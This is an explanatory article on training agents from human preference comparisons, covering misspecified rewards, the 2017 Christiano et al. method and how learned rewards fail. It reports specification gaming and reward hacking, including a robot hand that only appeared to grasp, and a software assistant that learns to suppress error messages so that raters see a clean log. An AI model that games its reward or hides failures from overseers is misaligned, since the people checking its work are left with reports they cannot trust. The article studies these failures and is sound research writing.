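# Learning a reward from human preferences as a remedy for misspecified rewards

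## Why replace a hand-written reward with human judgements

Learning a reward from human preferences is a way to train an artificial agent when nobody can write a formula for what it should do. People compare two short samples of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on those predictions instead of a hand-written score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) showed that the method could work on video games and simulated robots. Developers of language models later adopted it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

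### Reward functions and how they go wrong

The method is a variant of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game or the joint angles of a robot, and chooses an action. A *reward function* then gives it a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, here a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected total of those numbers as large as possible:

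J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

In this formula, π is the policy, r₀, r₁, r₂, ... are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count more than later ones. Training maximizes only this total, so a policy that repeatedly collects a small reward can score higher than one that does the job once and stops.

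OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a misspecified reward in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race and used it as the reward. The agent they trained went into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way.

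The game's score was a *misspecified reward*, meaning that maximising it did not produce what the designers wanted. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title term for the resulting behaviour, which satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In such cases the objective is at fault, since the learning algorithm has worked correctly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues state what a safe substitute would have to guarantee. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the *true reward*, the measure of what people want. The CoastRunners score did not meet this condition.

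Even careful people have reason to write rewards like this. A reward of 1 for winning a race and 0 for everything else would match the goal, but an untrained agent almost never wins by accident and so gets nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the designer has to think about the progress of learning as well as the resulting behaviour. Shaping is safe in one special form, where each bonus equals the change in a score assigned to the agent's situation, so a boat that circles back to its starting point gains no net bonus. Points for targets that keep reappearing don't take this form, so a boat can keep earning them by going in circles.

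Designers also leave things out of rewards. In a Lego-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the aim was to put a red block on top of a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by flipping the block over. Other rewards rest on unchecked assumptions. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. A stronger learning algorithm may find solutions like these when a weaker one does not, so a small error in the reward can matter more as algorithms improve.

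### Reward design by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often people with training in the field make such mistakes. They first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people from four American research universities an hour each with a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty. They called these participants experts, which is generous because seven were advanced undergraduates, though more than half were PhD students.

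The problem takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. One obvious correct choice was to give 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97 per cent of the participants shaped their rewards instead.

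Booth and colleagues tested each submission by computing the best policy under the participant's reward and checking, for every placement of food and water, whether it did as well as the best policy under the plain reward. Fifty-three per cent of the submissions failed. Most rewards passed when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent passed when they lay in opposite corners.

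One participant, for example, reasoned that having neither need was best (1.0), having both was worst (−1.0), and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so they chose 0.3 for hungry only and −0.35 for thirsty only. This is a reasonable ranking of situations. But an agent that keeps drinking at the water receives 0.3 on every step, while one that walks to the food risks becoming thirsty as well and receiving −1 on each step back. The best policy under this reward never eats. Most participants (83 per cent) set their numbers by ranking situations in this way, and only 30 per cent remarked that rewards add up over time.

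Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues found that, of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had tried but not submitted another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In separate computer experiments, the team ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance they led to. The rankings under different discount factors were barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12.

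A single toy task is not enough to estimate the error rate for the whole field. But the task was far easier than most that designers face, and the participants knew exactly what counted as success. Someone who wants a robot to tidy a kitchen has no such measure to check a reward against.

### Recognising good behaviour without producing it

The habit that tripped up these participants suggests dividing the work differently. People find it natural to say which of two situations is better, and given enough of these judgements, a program might work out numbers whose sum will lead an agent to the better one. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that checking whether a result is what you wanted is often easier than specifying it in advance. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to be a formula over the robot's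 sensor readings, and it is not clear what that formula would be, though anyone can see whether the egg is scrambled.

An older alternative to a hand-written reward is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies a person's demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores highest, then trains the agent on it. Demonstrations would probably have fixed the CoastRunners boat's behaviour, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course. OpenAI proposed them for that purpose, and also suggested that a very small amount of feedback on the agent's behaviour might have been enough.

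Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task. A person cannot easily steer a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human one. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of helicopter piloting, where a demonstrator must first become an expert, while a bystander can already tell good flying from bad. Swarms of small robots are even harder, because the designer knows what the swarm should achieve but usually doesn't know what each robot should do to achieve it.

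A good demonstration carries more information than a judgement. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) compared the two in *APRIL* on two small simulated tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's run, found an optimal policy in the second round of training on one task and after seven rounds on the other. Their method, which received only a judgement of whether each new run was better than the best so far, needed about 15 rounds on each task. The case for human judgements is therefore strongest where demonstrations are poor or impossible.

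### Earlier methods, 2009 to 2014

Researchers had been building on this premise for years before 2017. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, required the least skill and the most attention from the human. A trainer watched the agent and pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The program used the keypresses to fit a model of the feedback the trainer would give to any action in any situation, and the agent took the action with the highest predicted feedback. Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer already takes an action's long-term effects into account, so the program did not have to add up future feedback, the kind of summing that many of Booth's participants got wrong.

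Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, when most competing methods had learned nothing. The best competing method cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the agent acted every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond, so the program spread the credit for each keypress over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. This method works only if the quality of an action shows almost at once, and a person must be at the keyboard while the agent learns.

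Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), asked for rankings instead, with robot swarms in mind. A robot performs a complete run, and an expert ranks it against earlier runs. The program describes each run as a list u of the fractions of time the robot spent in various states, which it finds by clustering the robot's sensor and motor readings. It then looks for a list of weights w that makes the weighted sum ⟨w, u⟩ higher for the preferred run in each pair by at least a fixed margin, with a penalty for each pair that falls short. The robot searches for behaviour that combines a high weighted sum with some novelty, and shows the expert the result. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 runs on average, against 140 when the expert's rankings steered the search directly. The expert in this test was a short program that preferred whichever run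 came closer to the goal or got there sooner.

With rankings this costly, it pays to choose carefully which run to show next, and that was the contribution of APRIL a year later. Many different weightings fit the answers that the expert has given so far. For a candidate run u and the best run to date u*, Akrour and colleagues wanted the average, over all those weightings, of whichever run is worth more:

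EUS(u) = E[max(⟨w, u⟩, ⟨w, u*⟩)]

A candidate scores well if it is far better than the current best under some plausible account of the expert's preferences. The score is an average that is intractable to compute exactly, so the program approximates it. The comparison with demonstrations used two tasks, Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment in which the agent sets a drug dose for each of twelve months. A program again stood in for the expert.

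In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) supplied a formal framework for learning from preferences where numerical rewards are arbitrary. The standard case is medicine, where a designer who uses numbers must decide how large a penalty to assign to a patient's death, and it is hard to foresee how that choice will affect the treatment. Their program tries out the available actions in a given situation, follows each to its outcome, and learns to predict the ranking of the actions. In this first version, the rankings came from utilities that the program observed in the trial runs, not from human judgements.

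Looking at long runs is tedious, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), cut them down. Their expert saw two short stretches of behaviour that began from the same state, usually ten steps long, and said which was closer to the target behaviour. The program assumed that the expert had some ideal policy in mind and judged each stretch by its distance from what that policy would have done. With d₁ and d₂ for the two distances, the probability that the expert prefers the first stretch is

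P(first preferred) = Φ((d₂ − d₁)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert errs on close calls. To pick a question, one version of the program drew two policies that were both plausible given the answers so far and asked about a starting state where they behaved very differently. All this required a simulator that could start from any chosen state, and advance knowledge of which starting states were worth asking about. The answers came from a program with a hand-designed target policy.

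*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) accounted for users' mistakes in comparing runs. Its program assumed that a user may misjudge two runs of similar value but not two that differ by more than some unknown threshold. The program needed about two comparisons to balance a pole on a moving cart and about ten to teach a small humanoid robot a simple target pose. In experiments with simulated users, when the program underestimated a user's reliability, the user made more errors, because the program learned more slowly and kept presenting poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

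None of these methods was ready for use with the large neural networks that had come to dominate reinforcement learning. The learned value was typically a weighted sum of a short list of features, which is poorly suited to the raw pixels of a video game whether or not the features are hand-coded. Christiano and colleagues describe the features used by Akrour's group as hand-coded, which is accurate for the nine that described the cart and pole in 2014, but the features used in 2011 and 2012 came from clustering. The tasks were also small, and Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) note in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods for continuous control needed a known or estimated model of how the environment responds to actions.

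Human time was the tightest constraint. Deep networks could need thousands of hours of play to learn a game, and nobody can score every moment of it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Comparing whole runs was inefficient because the expert had to watch entire runs to give each answer. Christiano's group switched to clips of one to two seconds and collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had in 2012 and 2014, using less than ten times the human time.

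## Learning a reward from comparisons, step by step

The procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trains two neural networks together, the policy and a *reward model*. The reward model takes an observation and an action and outputs a numerical estimate of the reward for that step. The agent never receives the true reward, so it learns only from these estimates.

### The training loop

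At the start, the policy acts at random. A program records its behaviour and cuts out pairs of clips, each 1.5 seconds long for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for Atari video games. A human rater watches each pair and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. The program discards the "impossible to tell" answers and stores the rest. It then trains the reward model so that its scores predict the stored answers. The reward model scores every step the policy takes, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to increase its total score.

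Unlike Wilson's group, Christiano and colleagues did not need both clips to start from the same state, so a rater might have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one lying on the floor. They told raters to judge only what happened within each clip, not how the agent had reached its starting state.

All these jobs run at the same time. The policy keeps training while the rater thinks, and the reward it learns from changes as new answers reach the reward model. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly according to how well its recent actions scored, because these cope fairly well with a changing reward. *PEBBLE* (Lee and colleagues, 2021) later used an algorithm that learns faster by reusing old experience, but it had to rescore all of that experience after every update of the reward model.

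The rater does the most work at the beginning. Christiano's group collected a quarter of the comparisons for the robot tasks, and 500 for each Atari game, from a random policy. After that, the rate of labelling roughly halved each time the length of training doubled. Labelling continued throughout because a reward model trained only on early behaviour can mislead the policy later. The exact schedule seems to matter less. In experiments for *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, falling, constant and rising rates gave similar results on most tasks.

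### From comparisons to a reward

The rater never gives a number, so the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a clip is worth the sum of the rewards at its steps, and that the rater is more likely to choose the clip with the larger sum. If the reward model's predictions add up to R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B, then

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

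This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work similarly. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the predictions add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. People make careless mistakes even when one clip is far better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. The predicted chance then becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708, or 71 per cent.

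The program measures how badly the predictions fit the answers with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ_A ln P(A preferred) + μ_B ln P(B preferred)]

The sum runs over all the stored comparisons. If the rater chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the rater chose B, μ_A is 0 and μ_B is 1. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.35 if the rater prefers A, −ln 0.292 = 1.23 if the rater prefers B, and 0.79 for a tie.

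Training changes the reward model to reduce this loss. When the rater picks B, the predicted rewards for the steps in B go up and those for the steps in A go down. A single comparison doesn't show which moment in the clip made the difference, but over hundreds of comparisons, moments that often appear in winning clips end up with high rewards. The 10 per cent allowance also limits the harm from an accidental answer. Under the plain formula, if the rater rejects a clip whose predicted reward is 10 points higher, that comparison adds about 10 to the loss. With the allowance, no comparison can add more than 3.

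People may not judge clips by their summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it, while the other escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher sum, though most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. They collected human preferences in a grid world, where regret predicted the preferences better than summed reward did and led to policies that fitted them better.

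The instructions in the 2017 experiments told raters to consider only events they had seen, which pushed them towards the summed-reward assumption. Knox and colleagues suspect that instructions can influence how people judge, so the formula may fit people's judgments better under some instructions than others.

### Why the reward must be normalised

If the reward model added 5 to its output at every step, each 25-step clip would gain 125 points, but the difference between any two clips would stay the same, and so would every prediction. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot show whether an ordinary step is worth 5, 0 or −5, however many are collected. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse this kind of ambiguity in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and point out that it is harmless when every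 reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome.

Whether adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the agent's behavior depends on how episodes end. If every episode has the same length, an extra 5 points per step adds the same amount to every policy's total. If the agent can end an episode early, the extra points encourage it to prolong the episode, and a penalty of 5 per step encourages it to finish as soon as possible. Knox and colleagues proved that the summed-reward formula can fail to recover a suitable reward when episode lengths vary. Christiano's group had removed early endings for a different reason, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals information about the task. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

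The size of the rewards causes a more practical problem. The comparisons give some information about scale, since doubling all the rewards would change the predictions (the 73 per cent above would become 88). But that scale reflects how consistently people choose, which is unrelated to the size of reward that a learning algorithm handles well. The program therefore shifts the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues repeated this step every 100,000 agent steps and reported in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that training was very sensitive to the scale.

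Mistakes here are hard to spot. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes losing a couple of months to faulty normalisation of the rewards and pixel data. The reward model's accuracy at predicting comparisons had looked fine throughout, and Rahtz found the fault only by examining the predicted rewards.

### Evidence for the design choices

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores, though they published no measurements of this. They tested how well a reward model learns from each kind of feedback by using a *synthetic rater*, a program that answers according to the hidden true reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than the exact total reward of each clip, even though the total contains more information. This is probably because robot rewards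 vary greatly in size, which makes the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

Later work makes scores look more usable. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that its eight participants often gave different ratings to runs with similar true rewards, which supports the original worry. But agents trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback in ten environments, and found that several kinds performed competitively. Their simulated raters were consistent by design, so the experiment could not show whether people would rate consistently.

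The case for comparing clips rather than single frames is stronger. On the robot tasks, comparing single steps gave much worse results than comparing the same number of clips. Raters also needed time to understand what they were looking at, so cutting clips below one or two seconds saved little time, according to the conference version of the 2017 paper. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame watched. Lee and colleagues later confirmed the advantage of clips over single steps on a simulated four-legged robot.

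Christiano's group trained three reward models and averaged their normalised outputs. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, which left about 37 per cent of the data to check for overfitting. To choose which pairs to show raters, the program considered ten times as many as it needed and picked those on which the models' predictions differed most. A rater's answer is probably more informative when the models give clip A a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of winning than when all three give it 90 per cent.

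This idea had mixed results. On some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement on Atari and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it. Lee and colleagues found that it helped on the four-legged robot but not on two simpler ones. We can learn little from the 2017 experiments about whether three models work better than one, because the test with a single model also chose its questions at random.

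*B-Pref* gives some evidence for including the "tie" button. On the four-legged robot, synthetic raters who called close pairs a tie or skipped them taught the agent better than raters who always picked the clip with the higher reward. Wrong answers did much more damage, and agents often performed poorly when a synthetic rater gave the wrong answer one time in ten.

### Results on tasks with a known reward

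Christiano and colleagues tested the method mostly on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent, then used it to score the agent afterwards. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a robot run or balancing a pendulum, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This may be because the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. Incidental changes to the reward scale or the training settings might also be responsible, according to the conference version.

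On the Ant task, which involves a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones. The raters had instructions to prefer an upright robot first and a fast one second. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The instructions for the other robots were just as specific. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, raters had to look first at how far its centre moved to the right and then at how high it was. In effect, the researchers had written down the goal in English and the raters applied it. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a goal from comparisons when the raters have a short description of that goal. They provide less evidence about what happens when raters have to work out for themselves what is good.

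The human results also came from single runs, while the others were averaged over three or five runs. For two of the eight robot tasks, one of the paper's authors gave the answers because time was short. A single run is weak evidence in this field. When Rahtz repeated a setup that had worked on a very simple task, it succeeded only one time in three.

The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen, asked the raters to play each game for five minutes first, and collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. Human answers usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer. Results varied a lot between games:

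- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons came close to training on the true score or matched it.
- On Seaquest and Q*bert, agents with synthetic comparisons got near that level but learned more slowly. With human comparisons, the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, synthetic comparisons never matched the true score, though the agents improved substantially.
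- On Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons beat training on the true score.

Enduro gives points for overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance. Raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could start learning much earlier. But the baseline it beat was weak on this game, and it did only about as well as DQN, another algorithm trained on the true score. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), calls the Enduro result superhuman and says the method "failed to work at all" on Q*bert and Breakout, which is harsher than the paper's account of Breakout.

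The method took little human time. Raters needed three to five seconds for an average comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours for each experiment, and they gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36, for five hours at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for a day of computing. Those estimates cover one run of a working system, whereas Rahtz's attempt to reproduce it took eight months as a side project and about $850 of computing.

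### Behaviours without a reward function

Christiano and colleagues also tried three tasks that had no reward function. In less than an hour, they used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. In that time the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand:

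reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

Here "joint effort" is the sum of each joint's action times its speed. The formula rewards the robot for spinning backwards, and rewards it more when it is high up. It produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

In another experiment, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg, again in under an hour. In the last experiment, the goal was to stay level with the other cars in the game Enduro, even though the game's score rewards passing them. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for much of the game, though changes in the background disrupted this.

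The authors, who knew how the system worked, gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and judged the results by eye, with no score or independent judges to check their impressions against. The videos are good evidence that someone who knows the method can get a recognisable new behaviour quickly without writing a formula. They don't show how often it would fail, or how a rater unfamiliar with the system would do. The backflip comparison also rests on a single hand-written reward, which more work might have improved.

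None of the 2017 experiments tried to repair a score that agents were known to game, like the one in CoastRunners. Lee and colleagues came closer in 2021 with a simulated two-legged robot called Walker. When they trained it on its standard hand-written reward, it earned top scores while walking on only one leg. When they trained it on 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to walk on both. The researchers again made the comparisons themselves.

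## How a learned reward goes wrong, and how to tell

A policy trained on human comparisons maximises a learned reward, which can still be wrong. That reward depends on what the raters could see, what they took the goal to be, and which behaviour they happened to judge. The right fix depends on the source of the error, because more comparisons help with only some errors.

### When raters cannot see what matters

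OpenAI's 2017 announcement describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. The accompanying paper contains no grasping robot, so the evidence is a short description and a video. The case is still instructive because the reward model may have worked perfectly, since raters approved of pictures that looked like a grasp and the robot produced them.

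Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of this situation. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and compares two runs by what they are probably worth. Standard training then teaches the agent to maximise an apparent value:

apparent value = Σ P(what happened | what the rater saw) × value of what happened

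Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a fake one 0, and a rater who sees the hand in front of the object is 80 per cent sure that the grasp is real. The rater then values either one at 0.8. If a real attempt visibly fails one time in ten, it averages 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while a fake never visibly fails and always gets 0.8. Training therefore favours the fake, although a real attempt is truly worth 0.9 on average and a fake is worth 0.

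Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better than the truly best policy because raters overestimate it more. In the opposite error, *overjustification*, the agent gives up some true value to stop raters underestimating it. They proved that if the best-looking policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not best-looking, the best-looking policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

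Their examples use a software assistant that installs programs while the rater reads a log. In one example, the assistant can run a command that suppresses error messages, and it learns to do so if the rater is not suspicious enough of a silent log. In another, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who distrusts the silence teaches the assistant to print a long report that the rater would rather not read.

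More comparisons of the same logs cannot fix this, because the logs would still lack the same information. Lang's group tried telling the learning program what a simulated rater would believe on seeing each log. The agent then found the best policy in three of four test cases, where standard training had failed in all four, though the group attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, the agent still suppressed errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suppression, so the comparisons can determine only an average of the two rewards. Real raters' beliefs would also be unknown.

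Giving raters a better view is therefore the more practical repair, as it was for the robot hand. To find out whether they need one, someone can check a sample of highly rated runs using information the raters lacked, such as a second camera angle or the full error log. Lang and colleagues also mention the option of mixing a few judgements made with full information, which are harder to collect, with many that are easier to collect.

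### When raters reward something other than the goal

Raters who see everything may still teach the wrong task. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. The agents first imitated an expert's recorded play and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. A synthetic rater gave most of the answers, but the team also ran every game with contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning. Agents trained on the contractors' answers played better than those trained on synthetic answers only on BeamRider, and they played clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

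In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous maze of rooms, the contractors punished deaths, although deaths don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also seemed to favour clips of the agent exploring in a particular direction. This well-meant encouragement created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and pointless behaviour.

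The contractors gave wrong answers between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. Ibarz's group measured the effect of such mistakes by adding random errors to the synthetic answers. Error rates in this range made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. These effects were milder than those in the B-Pref tests on simulated robots.

These experiments suggest a way to find the fault when a task has a known score. If a reward model trained on synthetic answers tracks the score and one trained on human answers does not, the network can learn the task and the problem is in the human answers. Adding random errors to the synthetic answers then shows how much of the gap carelessness could explain. The rest probably comes from people having a different idea of the goal. It also helps to compare the human-trained reward with the score over long stretches of play. In Q*bert,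 where the player changes the colour of tiles, the human-trained model missed fine distinctions within 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

Raters get their idea of the goal partly from the people who hire them. The contractor guide in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* has a line or two for each game, and the entry for Breakout begins with "hit the ball with the paddle", before it mentions breaking blocks. A contractor who gave priority to the first instruction would reward hitting the ball, the behaviour that later caused trouble. The entry for Pong mentions only getting the ball past a paddle, so the guide cannot explain the trouble there. Enduro has two entries, one for passing cars and one for staying level with them, and switching between them changes the agent's goal without changing any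 code.

As on the robot tasks, part of the specification has moved into the guidance for raters, where it can be wrong in familiar ways. The guide calls shooting an enemy ship "good" and getting shot "very bad", but it doesn't specify how many hits offset one death. A rater has to decide that when comparing a clip with two hits and a death to a clip where nothing happens. Gaps in English instructions are less serious than gaps in code because raters can fill them with common sense, but different raters may fill them differently.

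Comparisons also lose information that a score contains. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip produces the same answer as comparing it with a 100-point clip. The reward model can learn the difference only if it also sees clips with scores in between. This was one reason their agents never learned to surface the submarine in Seaquest. Returning with a full load of divers is worth far more than shooting another enemy, and the comparisons did not convey how much more.

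Clearer guidance can fix raters' misunderstandings, and a small trial with a few raters can show how they interpret the guidance. Ibarz's group found that demonstrations gave the agent consistent direction for exploration, but human encouragement did not. Agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress in the games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

### When the reward model has no data

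The reward model also has to score behaviour that no rater has judged. Christiano's group tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won.

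A reward model can fail even when its data come from the whole of training. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their most successful runs, froze them so that they received no more comparisons, and trained new agents on them from scratch. Having a finished reward from the beginning should have made the task easier, but the new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, probably partly because the reward models were imprecise about when a reward was due, which agents could exploit in some games.

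The original agents had played well with the same reward models, so good play by the agent trained alongside a reward model is weak evidence that the reward is right. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with synthetic comparisons and the Half-Cheetah robot. The original agent trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps while the reward model was learning, with the same number of comparisons in each setting. The researchers then froze the reward models and trained 50 new agents on them for each setting. When the original agent had trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents did worse.

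McKinney and colleagues suspect that the skilled agent supplied too many clips of good running and too few of the stages in between, so the reward model gave beginners little guidance. If so, that lack of guidance was enough to make the new agents fail, even if they found no loophole in the reward. However, the effect did not appear in the group's small grid worlds, and Half-Cheetah has a very simple true reward.

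One of those grid worlds did show how a loophole can arise. It had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent rarely left that room, so the reward model had few examples from outside it and sometimes scored a square there higher than any square inside. New agents trained on such a model often did badly. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the stray high scores shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging had almost no effect on the original agent's performance, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the benefit.

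Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that even a very accurate reward model can lead to a very bad policy. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the best ordinary behaviour earns 0.9 per step. One region makes up 0.5 per cent of the training data, and every step there is really worth 0. A reward model scores those steps as 1 and gets everything else exactly right. Its mean error is

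0.005 × |1 − 0| + 0.995 × 0 = 0.005

or half of 1 per cent. But a policy that stays in the region has a predicted reward of 1 per step, which beats 0.9. Training sends the policy there, and it earns nothing. A test on fresh examples from the same source would also give an error of half a per cent, so it would offer no warning.

A small enough error is safe if the training data include every combination of situation and action. How small depends on the rarest combination. Even in the most favourable case, Fluri's guarantee requires

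mean error < (share of data in the rarest combination × tolerated loss) / √2

where the tolerated loss is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the rarest combination makes up one millionth of the data and the tolerated loss is 10 per cent, the mean error must stay below about 0.00000007. No realistic amount of training would achieve that.

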